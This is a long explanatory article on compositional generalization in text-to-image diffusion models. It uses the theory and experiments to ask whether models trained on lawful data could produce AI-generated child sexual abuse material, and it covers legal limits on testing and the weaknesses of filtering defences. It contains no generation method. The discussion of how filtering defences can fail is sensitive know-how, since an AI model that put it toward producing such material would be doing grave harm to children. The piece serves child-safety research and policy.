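# Can image models combine concepts they never saw together? Compositional generalization and the risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material

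## The question, the terms, and why it cannot be tested directly

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Many are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture is left. Text-to-image models can often correctly depict scenes that no one has ever photographed. Part of this ability is called compositional generalization, which means correctly depicting a combination of known concepts that never appeared together in training.

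The ability to combine concepts in new ways is much of what makes image models useful to illustrators and designers, but it is also a worry for child safety. A training set can still contain lawful pornography of adults and ordinary pictures of children after a developer deletes every known abusive image. Could a model trained on that set combine the two to produce sexualized depictions of minors, even though its training data contained none? Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means depictions of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. AI-generated CSAM is such material made or altered by a generative model, whether or not it depicts a real child.

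### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

Training begins with a large collection of captioned images. Developers usually gather the images from the web and use the short descriptions that site owners attach to them as captions. The largest public collections hold billions of image-caption pairs, too many to check by hand.

*Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as having three parts. A text encoder turns a caption into a list of numbers. An autoencoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers and can expand such an array back into a picture. The denoising network sits between them and generates the picture.

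A training step takes one captioned image, compresses it to an array x₀, and mixes in random noise ε:

x_s = a_s · x₀ + b_s · ε

Here s is the noise level. As s rises, the weight a_s falls from close to 1, which leaves the picture nearly intact, to close to 0, which leaves almost nothing but noise. The denoising network receives the noisy array, the noise level and the encoded caption c, and outputs an estimate of the noise, ε_θ(x_s, s, c), where θ is the network's parameters. The training procedure then adjusts θ to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_s, s, c)‖² and moves on to the next image. At high noise levels the caption is nearly the only clue to what the clean picture contained, so the network can reduce its error there only by learning what words such as "red" or "ball" imply about pixels.

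Generating a picture, or sampling, runs the process in reverse. The user supplies a description, the prompt p, and the program draws an array z of random noise. The network estimates the noise in the array, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. These two steps repeat until a clean array remains, which the autoencoder expands into an image. Creţu and colleagues write this procedure as x = M(p, z), where the image x depends on the model M, the prompt p and the starting noise z.

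Because z is random, the same prompt gives a different picture each time, so saying that a model "can" produce something is a claim about how often it does. If one attempt succeeds with probability r, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For example, a model that draws a blue cube correctly in one of twenty attempts on average has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct blue cube in 59 attempts. A low success rate therefore offers little protection when a person can keep trying.

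Whether a model "never saw" a combination depends on which part of the model is meant. According to Creţu and colleagues, developers normally train only the denoising network from scratch and use a ready-made text encoder and autoencoder. The text encoder was trained on other data, in which the words for a combination may have often appeared side by side even if none of the denoising network's training images showed it. Claims about absent combinations usually concern only the denoising network.

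### Concepts and combinations

Creţu and colleagues formally define a concept as a yes-or-no property together with a function that assigns "true" to every image depicting an object with that property and "false" to every other image. "Red", "cube" and "person under 18" are all concepts in this sense. A combination joins two or more concepts.

Suppose a researcher trains an image model on pictures of red balls, blue balls and red cubes, but leaves out blue cubes. Blue cubes are the held-out combination, because the training set includes blue objects and cubes but no blue cubes. The set's coverage is the share of all possible combinations that it contains, which here is three out of four. If the trained model reliably produces blue cubes when asked, that is compositional generalization. If it produces red cubes or blue balls instead, it has learned the parts but failed to combine them.

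Real training sets cover far less than three quarters of the possible combinations, because the number of combinations multiplies with each kind of concept. Ten colours, ten shapes, ten materials and ten backgrounds are only forty concepts, but they make 10,000 combinations, and no collection of photographs contains them all. A general-purpose image model therefore needs some ability to combine concepts it never saw together to be useful.

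Checking only whether two concepts both appear in an image can count a failure as a success. An image of a blue ball next to a red cube contains something blue and a cube, but no blue cube. Giving each property to the right object is the problem of attribute binding. Co-occurrence, the appearance of two concepts in one training image or caption, is likewise a looser relation than combination. In the example, "blue" and "cube" co-occur but are not combined.

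### Copying, filling in and combining

A model can arrive at an unwelcome image in three ways, and public discussion often runs them together.

Diffusion models sometimes copy an image from their training data almost exactly. The child-safety organization Thorn includes two studies of this copying in its recommended reading for developers. A model can copy an image only if that image, or one very similar to it, was in its training set.

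A model can also fill in between known examples. A model trained on small and large balls will probably produce medium ones, and one trained on red and blue balls may produce purple ones. These images are not copies of the training examples, but they fall within the range of those examples.

Combining is different, and a little geometry makes the difference exact. Write colour as 0 for red and 1 for blue, and shape as 0 for ball and 1 for cube. The training data of the example then occupy three corners of a square: (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Filling in produces weighted averages of these points; the purple ball is at (½,0). No weighted average ever reaches the blue cube at (1,1). The two coordinates of each training point add up to at most 1, the same holds for any average of them, and those of the blue cube add up to 2. What does reach the missing corner is a sum of changes:

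(1,1) = (0,1) + [(1,0) − (0,0)]

A blue cube can be made by starting with the red cube and applying the change from red to blue found in the balls. This works only if the change is the same for cubes as for balls. The square assumes it is, because it gives colour and shape an axis each. A trained network need not represent pictures that way, and if it has stored "blue ball" as a single unit, there is no separate colour change to apply.

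The distinction between filling in and combining is less clear for some properties than for others. Age is continuous, but the law makes it a yes-or-no concept with a cutoff at 18. An image just below that cutoff is similar to many lawful images of young adults, so a model might produce it without much combining.

If models could produce CSAM only by copying abusive images in their training data, removing those images would prevent it. Creţu and colleagues argue that this step is insufficient if models can also combine concepts, because a model trained on depictions of children and on adult sexual content might join the two without any CSAM in its data.

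### The claim as Thorn and the companies word it

The best-known statement of the risk is in *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of principles for AI companies. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, wrote it with All Tech Is Human and several AI companies. *Safety by Design* describes CSAM in the training data as one way models learn to reproduce abusive content. It adds that some models' "compositional generalization capabilities further allow them to combine concepts", such as "adult sexual content and non-sexual depictions of children". Thorn uses "adult sexual content" to mean pornographic or sexually explicit material containing only adults.

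This claim is about "some models", without naming any or giving a rate, and it concerns a capability of the model, separate from what is in the data. According to a later footnote, which is more cautious than the main text, when and how models combine attributes is "still an open area of research". The footnote adds that "some evidence" suggests a model may readily produce AI-generated CSAM if it readily produces each ingredient and combines concepts well in general.

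Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* repeats the sentence word for word among the company's own commitments. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) also prints it and lists the companies that joined in April 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. These companies agreed to act on the risk, which they could do without having measured it, so their agreement does not independently confirm the sentence. The progress report relies on what companies told Thorn about their own conduct, which Thorn did not audit.

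There was little research behind the sentence in 2024. Thorn cites two technical studies to support its recommendation to separate the two kinds of content in training data. In one, Maya Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on a synthetic task. The other used synthetic tasks to study transformers, the type of network behind language models. A year later, Creţu and colleagues cited the same Okawa study when they stated that models may combine concepts that appear only separately in the data. A good part of the policy discussion therefore relies on one line of laboratory work.

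The claim tends to get stronger when people retell it. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, summarizes Thorn's view roughly as saying that any model able to draw both a child and a naked adult can also produce sexualized images of minors. In its footnote, Thorn claims only that a model with both abilities "may" do so if it also has strong compositional ability. Mithani's summary omits that last condition. The cube example shows why it is needed, since a model may produce excellent red cubes and blue balls and still fail to produce a blue cube.

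Thorn's own researchers also treat the question as open. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues at Thorn and Carnegie Mellon University, lists 15 open problems, including whether developers can selectively block a model from combining high-risk concepts such as children and sexual material.

### Why the legal definition makes this a question about composition

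The US Department of Justice defines CSAM as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Creţu and colleagues point out that this definition combines two concepts, an age and a kind of conduct. Either concept can be lawfully depicted without the other, but depicting them together is an offence.

The problem has the same structure as the example with the cubes. Two ages, adult and minor, and two kinds of content, sexual and non-sexual, make four combinations. Lawful training data can contain three of them: adults in non-sexual pictures, adults in sexual ones, and children in non-sexual ones. A careful developer excludes the fourth, sexual images of children. Every sexual image in the training data then shows adults, so the model has no example of sexual content without them. Research on composition uses colours, shapes and other harmless material to test whether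 models still learn such properties separately.

The parallel is imperfect. Training data sometimes contains the fourth combination, as the discovery of suspected CSAM in the public dataset LAION-5B showed. The two concepts are also less clearly defined than "blue" and "cube". Creţu and colleagues consider "person under 18" the narrower and clearer of the two and call sexually explicit conduct hard to define. Thorn notes that material can count as CSAM without showing a child engaged in sexual activity, so the unlawful category is wider than a simple combination of the two concepts suggests.

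### Why nobody can publish a direct test

A direct experiment would settle much of this question. Researchers would assemble training data with both lawful ingredients, verify that the data contain no CSAM, train a model, and count how often it produces the missing combination. The last step is a crime in the United States and many other countries, because each successful trial would produce an illegal image.

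Mithani reported in September 2025 that US federal law gives neither companies nor researchers any protection when they test whether a model can create CSAM. Some states, including Arkansas, have exempted adversarial testing from their own statutes, but a state exemption does not protect anyone from stricter federal law. Kale and colleagues write that CSAM is illegal in most countries, and that even an audit that tries to recover abusive training images by prompting a model violates US law. Creţu and colleagues, who work at institutions in Switzerland, Germany and the United States, describe generating CSAM as illegal in their jurisdictions as well as unethical. Countries differ on whether wholly fictional images such as drawings are illegal, so the status of some AI-generated material is disputed, but this does not make research on realistic images legally safe.

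The bar on testing affects the people who would naturally do it. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that Thorn would test models more itself but holds back because nobody can tell which parts of the testing are legally risky. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has proposed that Congress pass a narrow safe harbour for testers. She also suggested a public letter from the Department of Justice, which in 2022 adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer-crime statute. Because offenders could pose as safety staff to claim the safe harbour, Pfefferkorn would limit it to a company's employees and contractors.

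Companies have promised to test their models as far as the law allows. Stability AI commits to stress-testing its models for this capability "within the bounds of law", a phrase taken from Thorn. In practice, this often means testing related, lawful outputs instead of the prohibited ones. Thorn suggests that a developer might check separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and realistic depictions of children, then draw an inference from the two results. Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* also points testers towards content and scenarios they can lawfully examine. According to Mithani, few companies speak publicly about such tests, possibly for fear of legal consequences. Firms may therefore have results that outsiders cannot assess.

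Direct testing faces obstacles besides the law. A test could prove that a model can produce a given kind of image, but proving that it cannot would require trying every prompt with every starting noise, which is infeasible. Creţu and colleagues judge current theory too immature to supply a proof instead. Viewing abusive images also harms the people who do it, and Kale and colleagues count this risk of trauma among the reasons why child safety fits badly with the usual methods of AI safety, which rely on humans looking at outputs.

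### What indirect evidence can show

All public evidence therefore reaches the question by a detour, and each detour loses something different.

Mathematical theory can give exact conditions under which a model trained on some combinations must get the others right, or must fail, but it mostly doesn't establish whether a large commercial model meets them. Controlled experiments, in which researchers train models with certain combinations left out, are the only source of evidence where someone knows for certain what was absent from the data. This is easy to know for simple shapes and very hard for web-scale collections, so the cleanest results come from small models and simple pictures.

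Researchers can ask a full-sized released model for odd but harmless combinations and count the correct pictures, but they rarely know whether a combination was absent from the training data or just rare. Success may therefore reflect a few overlooked training examples. Failure is ambiguous too, because the same model might succeed if the prompt were worded differently.

Audits of training data can help establish whether the unlawful combination was really missing, a question that comes first. Reports from hotlines and police show what offenders have made, but seldom how the model gained the ability to make it. Thorn reports that offenders also fine-tune widely shared models, training them further on existing abuse imagery. An image from such a model is not evidence that the original could combine lawful concepts without that extra training.

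The experiments closest to the real case use a proxy concept, a harmless combination that stands in for one that researchers may not generate. Creţu and colleagues chose a child wearing glasses. Glasses, like nudity, can change how recognizable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child, but they raise no ethical concern. The team wanted to measure what happens when a developer removes images of children from the training data. It did not hold pictures of children in glasses out of the unfiltered sets, so the results bear more directly on filtering than on whether models can combine concepts they never saw together. Creţu and colleagues caution that CSAM is more complex than their proxy and that a model's abilities may differ between the two.

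Another approach tests a model for harmful capabilities without generating any output. Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes one such technique, developed by researchers at MIT and elsewhere. If the technique proves reliable, it would avoid the central legal difficulty, but checking its results against real outputs for this capability would fall under the same prohibition.

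## Theory: why a model could draw a combination it has never seen

Training adjusts the denoising network only on pictures in its training set, so it doesn't require the network to draw a blue cube well if the set has none. If the model can draw one, the ability must come from how the network's estimates extend to descriptions and pictures outside that set. Some theorists show that a model's estimates for two concepts can be added to give an estimate for both together. Others start from the limits of the network, which often computes each part of a picture only from nearby parts and so cannot copy whole training images.

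### The score

Let p(x) be the probability density of pictures: large for pictures that resemble the training data, and practically zero for random static. The score is the gradient of its logarithm:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

The gradient has one number for each entry of the array x. Together these numbers give the direction of change that raises log p(x) fastest. If x is a single quantity that follows a normal distribution N(μ, σ²), with mean μ and variance σ², then the score is s(x) = (μ − x)/σ². The score is positive below the mean, negative above it and zero at the mean, and a smaller variance makes it steeper.

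Nobody has to calculate p(x) to train a diffusion model. The noise estimate with the smallest average squared error is a rescaled score:

∇ log p_s(x_s | c) = −ε_θ(x_s, s, c) / b_s

Here p_s is the density of the training pictures after mixing in noise at level s. By subtracting estimated noise, the sampling program therefore moves the array towards more probable pictures. The network supplies the score s(x | c) of pictures that fit a caption c or, if the caption is blank, the unconditional score s(x), which covers pictures of every kind.

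### The composition rule

Take two concepts a and b. By Bayes' theorem, the density of pictures that have both is

p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x) · p(a, b | x),

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that does not depend on x". Now assume that a and b are conditionally independent given the image: for a fixed picture, learning that a applies gives no further information about b. Then p(a, b | x) = p(a | x) · p(b | x). A second use of Bayes' theorem gives p(a | x) ∝ p(x | a)/p(x), and likewise for b, so

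p(x | a, b) ∝ p(x | a) · p(x | b) / p(x).

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and taking gradients removes the constant factors:

s(x | a, b) = s(x | a) + s(x | b) − s(x)

A program can calculate everything on the right without a single example labelled as both a and b.

The independence assumption is weaker than it looks, because it does not require blue things and cubes to be unrelated in the world. Creţu and colleagues define a concept as a yes-or-no property of the image. Under that definition, fixing the image fixes both answers, so the assumption holds automatically. A small example helps to show that the problem is elsewhere.

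### Two numbers in place of a picture

Suppose a "picture" is just two numbers, x and y. In the background data, which here stand in for pictures of every kind, both follow N(0, 1). Concept a sets the first number to N(3, 0.25) and leaves the second alone. Concept b does the same to the second number and leaves the first alone. The scores are:

- background: (−x, −y)
- concept a: (12 − 4x, −y)
- concept b: (−x, 12 − 4y)

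Adding the last two and subtracting the first gives (12 − 4x, 12 − 4y), which is the score of a distribution centred on (3, 3) with variance 0.25 in each direction. Neither concept has many examples near that point. Only about one in 245 examples of concept a has both numbers between 2.5 and 3.5, while 47% of the composed distribution falls in that square.

The concepts conflict if concept a sets the first number to N(3, 0.25) and concept b sets the same number to N(−3, 0.25). The sum is then (12 − 4x) + (−12 − 4x) + x = −7x, which is the score of N(0, 1/7). This distribution centres on 0, an ordinary background value that is six standard deviations from the mean of either concept. It also varies less than the data of either concept, so the rule produces the wrong answer consistently.

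### Composable diffusion

*Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the rule to generate pictures. At each denoising step, the method runs the model once for each concept and once with no concept, then combines the outputs as above, with an adjustable weight on each concept. The model needs no further training.

They tested the method on CLEVR, a synthetic collection of scenes with simple coloured solids. Each of the 30,000 training images was labelled with the position of one object. The model succeeded in 86.4% of images when asked for an object at one given position, 59.2% when asked for objects at two positions at once, and 31.4% for three. The best competing method reached 70.5%, 28.2% and 7.3%. If each placement had succeeded independently at the single-object rate, the method would have reached about 75% for two and 65% for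 three, so combining the scores introduced additional errors. The training images contained up to five objects each, so the model had already been trained on scenes with three objects, and only the request for several positions at once was new.

Liu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in composing text descriptions. In the first, the model lacked one of the concepts. The released model they used had been built to avoid images of people, and it could not combine "person" with anything else. In the second, the model attached a property to the wrong object, so a bear in a red forest became a red bear. In the third, which resembles the competing concepts above, the model merged two objects. A bird and a flower became a bird-shaped object in the colours of a flower, and a dog and a sofa became a furry sofa. This usually happened when both objects belonged in the centre of the image.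 The team also had limited success composing models trained on different datasets, so their results concern combining several queries to one model.

With an ordinary prompt, the user describes the whole scene at once and the network returns one score for it, without applying the rule. That score may or may not be close to the sum of the separate scores. *OOD Generalization as a Bifurcation Problem* (2026) calls the single score joint and the sum decomposed, and reports that joint scoring frequently collapses on combinations outside the training data. A model could therefore fail on a plain description of a combination even though its separate scores add up to it.

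### When adding scores provably works

In the two-number example, the rule made a rare combination common, but the combination was never absent, because a normal distribution never reaches zero. Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that the derivation fails when a combination is truly missing. Suppose every training image has one object, in either the lower left or the upper right corner. An image with objects in both corners has zero density under each concept, so the product of those densities is also zero. The derivation fails at its first step, because p(x | a, b) presupposes a distribution in which a and b can occur together, and the training data define no such distribution. Noise gives every array some positive density, so a program can still compute the sum at each denoising step, but the derivation no longer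 guarantees what those steps will produce.

Bradley and colleagues therefore define success differently. For each concept, they specify which aspect of the picture should carry over, such as the style of one concept's pictures and the content of another's. A projective composition is any distribution of pictures that matches each concept's data in the aspect specified for that concept. It can consist entirely of pictures that appear in none of the concepts' data.

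They then prove that a condition they call factorized conditionals is enough for adding scores to achieve this. The coordinates of the picture must divide into separate groups, one for each concept and one for the rest, and these groups must vary independently of one another in the background data. Each concept may change only its own group, leaving all the others distributed as in the background, and must keep its group independent of them. Ordinary diffusion sampling with the summed scores then draws each group exactly as its own concept would. The first two-number example meets the condition, with one number per group, so the result would hold even if the examples of a and b never came near (3, 3).

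The choice of background strongly affects whether composition works. Bradley and colleagues trained models on CLEVR scenes with a single object at a fixed place, then tried to combine up to nine objects. With empty scenes as the background, composition worked for several objects but then deteriorated, partly because objects cast shadows and hide one another, which breaks the independence of the groups. With the unconditional distribution as the background, as in the rule derived from Bayes' theorem, composition failed entirely and often produced no objects. The same analysis helps explain why Liu and colleagues succeeded with the unconditional score. Their training scenes contained several random objects, which approximate fairly well a background that varies independently of the one labelled object.

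A held-out combination necessarily breaks the condition. The earlier training set contained red balls, blue balls and red cubes. Let the first number be colour, with red near 0 and blue near 3, and the second be shape, with balls near 0 and cubes near 3. Every blue object in the data is a ball, so the concept "blue" also fixes the shape near 0. Every cube is red, so "cube" also fixes the colour near 0. If these accidental settings also have variance 0.25, and the background stays at N(0, 1), the summed score for colour is (12 − 4x) − 4x + x = 12 − 7x. This is zero at about 1.7, and the same happens for shape, so the rule produces something between red and blue and between a ball and a cube.

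These are the scores a network would have if it reproduced its training data faithfully. A network that had learned to treat "cube" as shape alone would have different scores, and it could draw the blue cube.

### Why an exact score would only copy

The most complete account of such departures comes from Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. They begin with a known puzzle. For a finite training set of pictures x₁, x₂ and so on, the exact score at noise level s is

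s(x) = (1/b_s²) · Σᵢ Wᵢ(x) · (a_s·xᵢ − x),

where Wᵢ(x) is the probability that the noisy array x started out as training picture i. Each training picture pulls on the array in proportion to this probability. As the array moves closer to one picture, that picture becomes a likelier origin and pulls harder, until all the probability rests on it. A model with the exact score therefore ends at a training image every time. Whatever is new in a diffusion model's output results from a failure to learn the function that training aims at.

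Kamb and Ganguli trace the failure to two properties of convolutional networks, a common design for processing images. The first is locality, which means that the output at one pixel depends only on a surrounding patch of the image. The second is equivariance, which means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network treats a patch the same way wherever it sits. They derived the best possible score under these restrictions. It has the same form as the formula above, but each pixel now has its own set of probabilities over training patches. Distant parts of the picture can therefore match patches from different training images, producing a mosaic. In their simplest case, the training set is one black image and one white image. An exact model can produce only those two, while a model restricted to patches of three by three pixels can produce a huge number of black-and-white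 patterns.

The theory predicts individual pictures. Starting from the same noise, the formula and trained convolutional networks produced closely matching images, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matching network on each of four standard collections of small images (an r² of 1 would be a perfect match). The formula also reproduced errors such as trousers with three legs, which arise because the patches are only a few pixels wide late in the process, so distant parts of the image develop independently. The fit is weaker for networks with attention, a mechanism that links distant parts of an image and is used heavily in modern text-to-image models. On one such network the median r² fell to 0.77, though the exact score, which copies training images, reached only 0.48.

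A patch mosaic can put the trees from one training image beside the house from another. It is harder to see how a mosaic would make a blue cube if no training image contained one, since colour and shape occupy the same pixels.

Locality is also not the whole explanation. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) compares slightly different networks trained on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and started from the same noise. The standard design produced fairly realistic faces that matched no training image. Adding one pooling layer, which widens the area each output pixel depends on, led mostly to copies, and removing one led to distorted faces. Other small design changes also altered the results markedly, even though they left this area unchanged. The authors conclude that new images come from an interaction between the data and the network's design.

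One of their theorems can be applied to the blue cube. If the network can compute only a linear function of the noisy array, the model generates a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of its training data. When the training data are the three corners (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) in equal numbers, the density at the missing corner (1,1) is e⁻³, or about a twentieth, of the density at each training corner. With an exact score, it would be zero. The linear model also generates a great deal of nonsense, and its single most likely output is the average of all three training corners.

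### Locality in the description as well as the picture

The question of combining concepts mainly arises in models that follow flexible descriptions, which Kamb and Ganguli did not study. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (Bradley, 2025) extends locality to the description. In a local conditional score, the value at each pixel depends on a limited set of other pixels and on only a few relevant parts of the description. If a prompt asks for one object on the left and another on the right, the pixels on the left depend only on the first part of the prompt.

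Bradley proves that a model has a particular score of this kind exactly when its distribution splits into independent pieces, each governed by one condition:

p(x | c₁, …, c_k) = p(x_rest) · p(x_{M₁} | c₁) · … · p(x_{M_k} | c_k)

Here M₁ to M_k are separate groups of pixels. This is the earlier condition for adding scores, applied within one model that receives the whole description at once. If the pieces are only nearly independent, the local score is still nearly right, and the error shrinks as noise increases. A model could therefore settle the broad layout of an unfamiliar scene early, while noise is high, and leave the details to local denoising.

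To test the idea, Bradley trained models on CLEVR images with one to three objects, then asked them to generate images with more. The models differed only in how their training images were labeled. When a grid marked the position of every object, the model could place up to seven; at seven, 808 of 1,024 images had the right number. The model could place only two objects when the grid marked one chosen at random, and three when the labels listed every position in arbitrary order. Only the model that reached seven had local conditional scores.

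That is a correlation, but Bradley also tested whether locality was the cause. She took the model that had stopped at two, changed it so that each patch received only the labels inside it, and retrained it on the same images and labels. It then reached nine. This is good evidence that locality can cause combination in simple scenes where objects are in separate places.

For concepts that share pixels, such as a style and a subject, both of Bradley's papers use feature space, the network's internal description of a picture. There, "watercolour" and "cat" might occupy separate coordinates even though they affect the same pixels. Bradley and colleagues prove that if any smooth and reversible change of coordinates separates the concepts, the composed distribution is correct in those coordinates, and nobody has to know what the coordinates are. But they found no general guarantee that a diffusion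 program can sample from that distribution, because adding noise to pixels disturbs the separation. In one experiment, yellow composed with blue, cyan and magenta but not with red, green, brown or grey. In principle all the pairs should have composed, but sampling worked only where the two colours altered different colour channels.

There is little evidence that large models have such separated features. Bradley measured a released text-to-image model's internal response to 24 prompts about animals, art styles, foods and accessories. If two concepts are perfectly separated, the cosine similarity of their responses is zero. The similarity was 0.27 to 0.33 for prompts from different categories and 0.41 to 0.47 for prompts from the same category, so the categories are distinguishable but far from independent. Similarity within categories was 1.4 to 1.6 times the similarity between them, which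 is barely better than the ratio of 1.42 she found for the pixels of the output. She calls these results only suggestive.

She also examined a model trained on 50 million Flickr images whose captions she could search. No caption described anything like a cow jumping over a candlestick, yet the model drew some plausible images of one. The captions did include a cat eating sushi, which sounds about as unlikely. Her search would have missed any scene that the captions didn't mention, and Bradley gives no success rate, but this example is closer than the CLEVR tests to the combinations people worry about.

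### Looking for the parts inside a trained model

All these methods need a label or a word to specify each concept. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, ask whether a trained model's score already contains usable parts that nobody has named. They add noise to one picture of an unseen combination and follow the score uphill to a nearby peak of the density. The peaks resemble individual training images at low noise and merge into broader types, such as a general class of object, at higher noise. The method collects peaks from several noise levels, keeps those that best explain the starting picture, and multiplies them into a new distribution to sample from.

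Multiplying could easily cause the same failure as before, where concepts centred on 3 and −3 average out to 0. Wang and colleagues avoid this by weighting the peaks separately in each dimension, so that the peak closest to the starting picture dominates in that dimension. On held-out combinations of coloured digits and of facial attributes, the method did better than using the starting picture alone or the nearest class the model had been trained on. But it needs the starting picture both to find the peaks and to set the weights. The experiment supports the idea that a trained score contains reusable parts, but it does not show whether the model would combine them from a description alone.

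### Where photographs and captions break the assumptions

The proofs work best when each concept occupies its own part of the image. The two concepts in the legal definition of CSAM both concern the same person, so dividing the image into regions cannot separate them. Any separation would have to exist in the model's internal features. Bradley and colleagues illustrate the difference with two harmless pairs. "Photo of a dog" composed well with "photo, with red hat", but composing "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" gave strange results because both determine the subject of the image. No theorem establishes which of these pairs age and sexual content resemble. The lawful training data also have the same defect as the red cubes, because every sexual image in them shows an adult.

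Photographs contain many such accidental links even when no one has deliberately held out any combinations. Bananas are usually yellow, and camels usually stand on sand. A network trained on photographs is therefore under less pressure to learn "yellow" or "camel" as a separate property than one trained on a balanced set of coloured solids.

Conditional independence holds automatically for true yes-or-no properties of an image, but it is not guaranteed for captions, because people choose what to mention. They mention a banana's colour when it is unusual and omit it otherwise, so whether "yellow" appears depends on what else the caption describes. Captions also omit most of what a picture shows, which makes them closer to the incomplete labels that limited Bradley's second model than to the full ones. It is unknown whether that effect carries over to text at web scale.

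Even with suitable concepts, the network has to estimate the scores accurately in a region where it had few or no examples. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard diffusion models often fail at this. In its experiments, errors in the learned score did far more damage than imperfect sampling when the target lay outside the training data. The paper conjectures that in some realistic settings no technique applied at generation time can produce the target efficiently. This does not rule out the successes above, but it is a reason not to assume that a better sampling method could always recover a missing combination.

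This theory doesn't predict how often a commercial model will succeed. The proofs show what is possible under certain conditions, and nobody has verified those conditions for age and sexual content or for most other pairs of concepts. Success rates have to be measured in experiments. Those in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) suggest that the number of different combinations in the data matters more than the number of images.

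## Controlled experiments: models trained with some combinations left out

In a controlled experiment, researchers usually write a program that draws and labels simple coloured shapes, so they know exactly which combinations the training set lacks.

*Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) introduced the design that much of this work follows. It is the study of diffusion models that Thorn cites.

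### Eight combinations, four of them in training

Each picture shows one object, which is a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. That makes eight combinations. The training set contained the large red circle and the three combinations that differ from it in just one property: the large red triangle, the large blue circle and the small red circle. The other four were held out.

The model received a three-digit code instead of a caption, with one digit for each property. Okawa and colleagues chose codes because a text encoder might not keep the properties separate, and if the model then failed to combine them, the encoder could be the cause.

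They measure how unfamiliar a combination is by its concept distance, the number of properties in which it differs from the nearest combination in the training set. The large blue triangle is at distance 1, because it differs from the large red triangle in the training set only in colour. The small blue triangle is at distance 2, because it differs from every training combination in at least two properties.

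The model learned to draw the combinations in order of distance. By the fourth pass through the training set, it drew shapes and sizes roughly right, but until about the tenth it drew nearly everything in red. Blue appeared in the held-out combinations at distance 1 around the twentieth pass, and the model drew small blue triangles around the fortieth. When the team added background colour as a fourth property, the model learned combinations at distance 3 last.

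Three small classifiers, called probes, classified the shape, colour and size of each picture. The team trained these probes on the diffusion model's training pictures, so the probes had never seen the held-out combinations and might have misclassified them. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different network and trained their probes on all eight combinations. Their diffusion model was correct in 99.0% of pictures at distance 1 and 96.9% at distance 2, so probe errors do not seem to explain the original result. A diffusion model can combine properties almost perfectly without any example of the combination, at least when the pictures are this simple and the labels this exact.

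### Why success looks sudden

For most of the training run, the model seemed unable to draw a small blue triangle, and then it learned quickly. This is partly because Okawa and colleagues score a picture by multiplying the probabilities that the three probes assign to the correct shape, colour and size. If each probability is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, the score is 0.5³ ≈ 0.13. At 0.7 each it is 0.34, and at 0.9 each it is 0.73. Each step raises the probabilities by 0.2, but the second step adds more to the score.

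The jump was sharper in this experiment because shape and size became reliable well before colour did. Suppose the probabilities for shape and size are 0.95 and the one for colour is 0.1. The average is 0.67, which looks like good progress, but the product is only 0.09. Once colour also reaches 0.95, the product is 0.86. The product is the more useful score for anyone who wants a small blue triangle, because a small red one is wrong.

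Okawa and colleagues describe the general pattern with a simple model. Suppose a combination requires n separate abilities, and the network has a probability p of acquiring each one in any training step. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p = 0.01, a single ability takes 230 steps to reach a probability of 90%. Three abilities together take 335 steps, and ten take 454. The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities, so a network that keeps training can gain many combinations in a short period. The formula assumes that the network learns each ability independently and never loses one, and real networks can violate both assumptions.

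A success rate near zero is therefore weak evidence of how close a model is to succeeding at a combination. The model may lack all the abilities it needs, or it may lack only one and acquire it with slightly more training.

### Too few examples and misleading ones

Okawa and colleagues also tested how often the model had to see an ingredient. They varied the number of large blue circles, the only blue objects in the training set, between 0 and 300. About ten were enough for the model to start learning to change colour. When they did the same with large red triangles, the only triangles, the model learned to change shape only above a higher threshold. In both cases, the model needed more examples to produce the held-out combinations than to produce the training combination.

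The team notes that developers cannot practically filter a large collection perfectly, but that if the remaining examples of a sensitive concept stay below the threshold, the model may never learn to produce it. That would be good news for child filtering, the removal of images of children, which always misses some. However, thresholds differed clearly even between two properties of the same simple objects, and nobody knows how to calculate one for a photograph of a person. The experiment also tested only what happens when an ingredient is scarce, not what happens when a few examples of the forbidden combination itself remain in the data.

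The choice of combinations can matter as much as their number. In another experiment, the training set again had four combinations, with both values of every property, but all the small objects were blue triangles. When the team asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Further training on one of the missing combinations did not fix this, and in some cases it overwrote what the model had already learned.

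Small objects were all alike in both training sets. In the first set, they were all red circles, but the set also contained large red circles, so the model could compare pictures that differed only in size. The second set had no such pair for size. A model can still learn a property separately from the others it always appears with if the training data include examples that differ only in that property.

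### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

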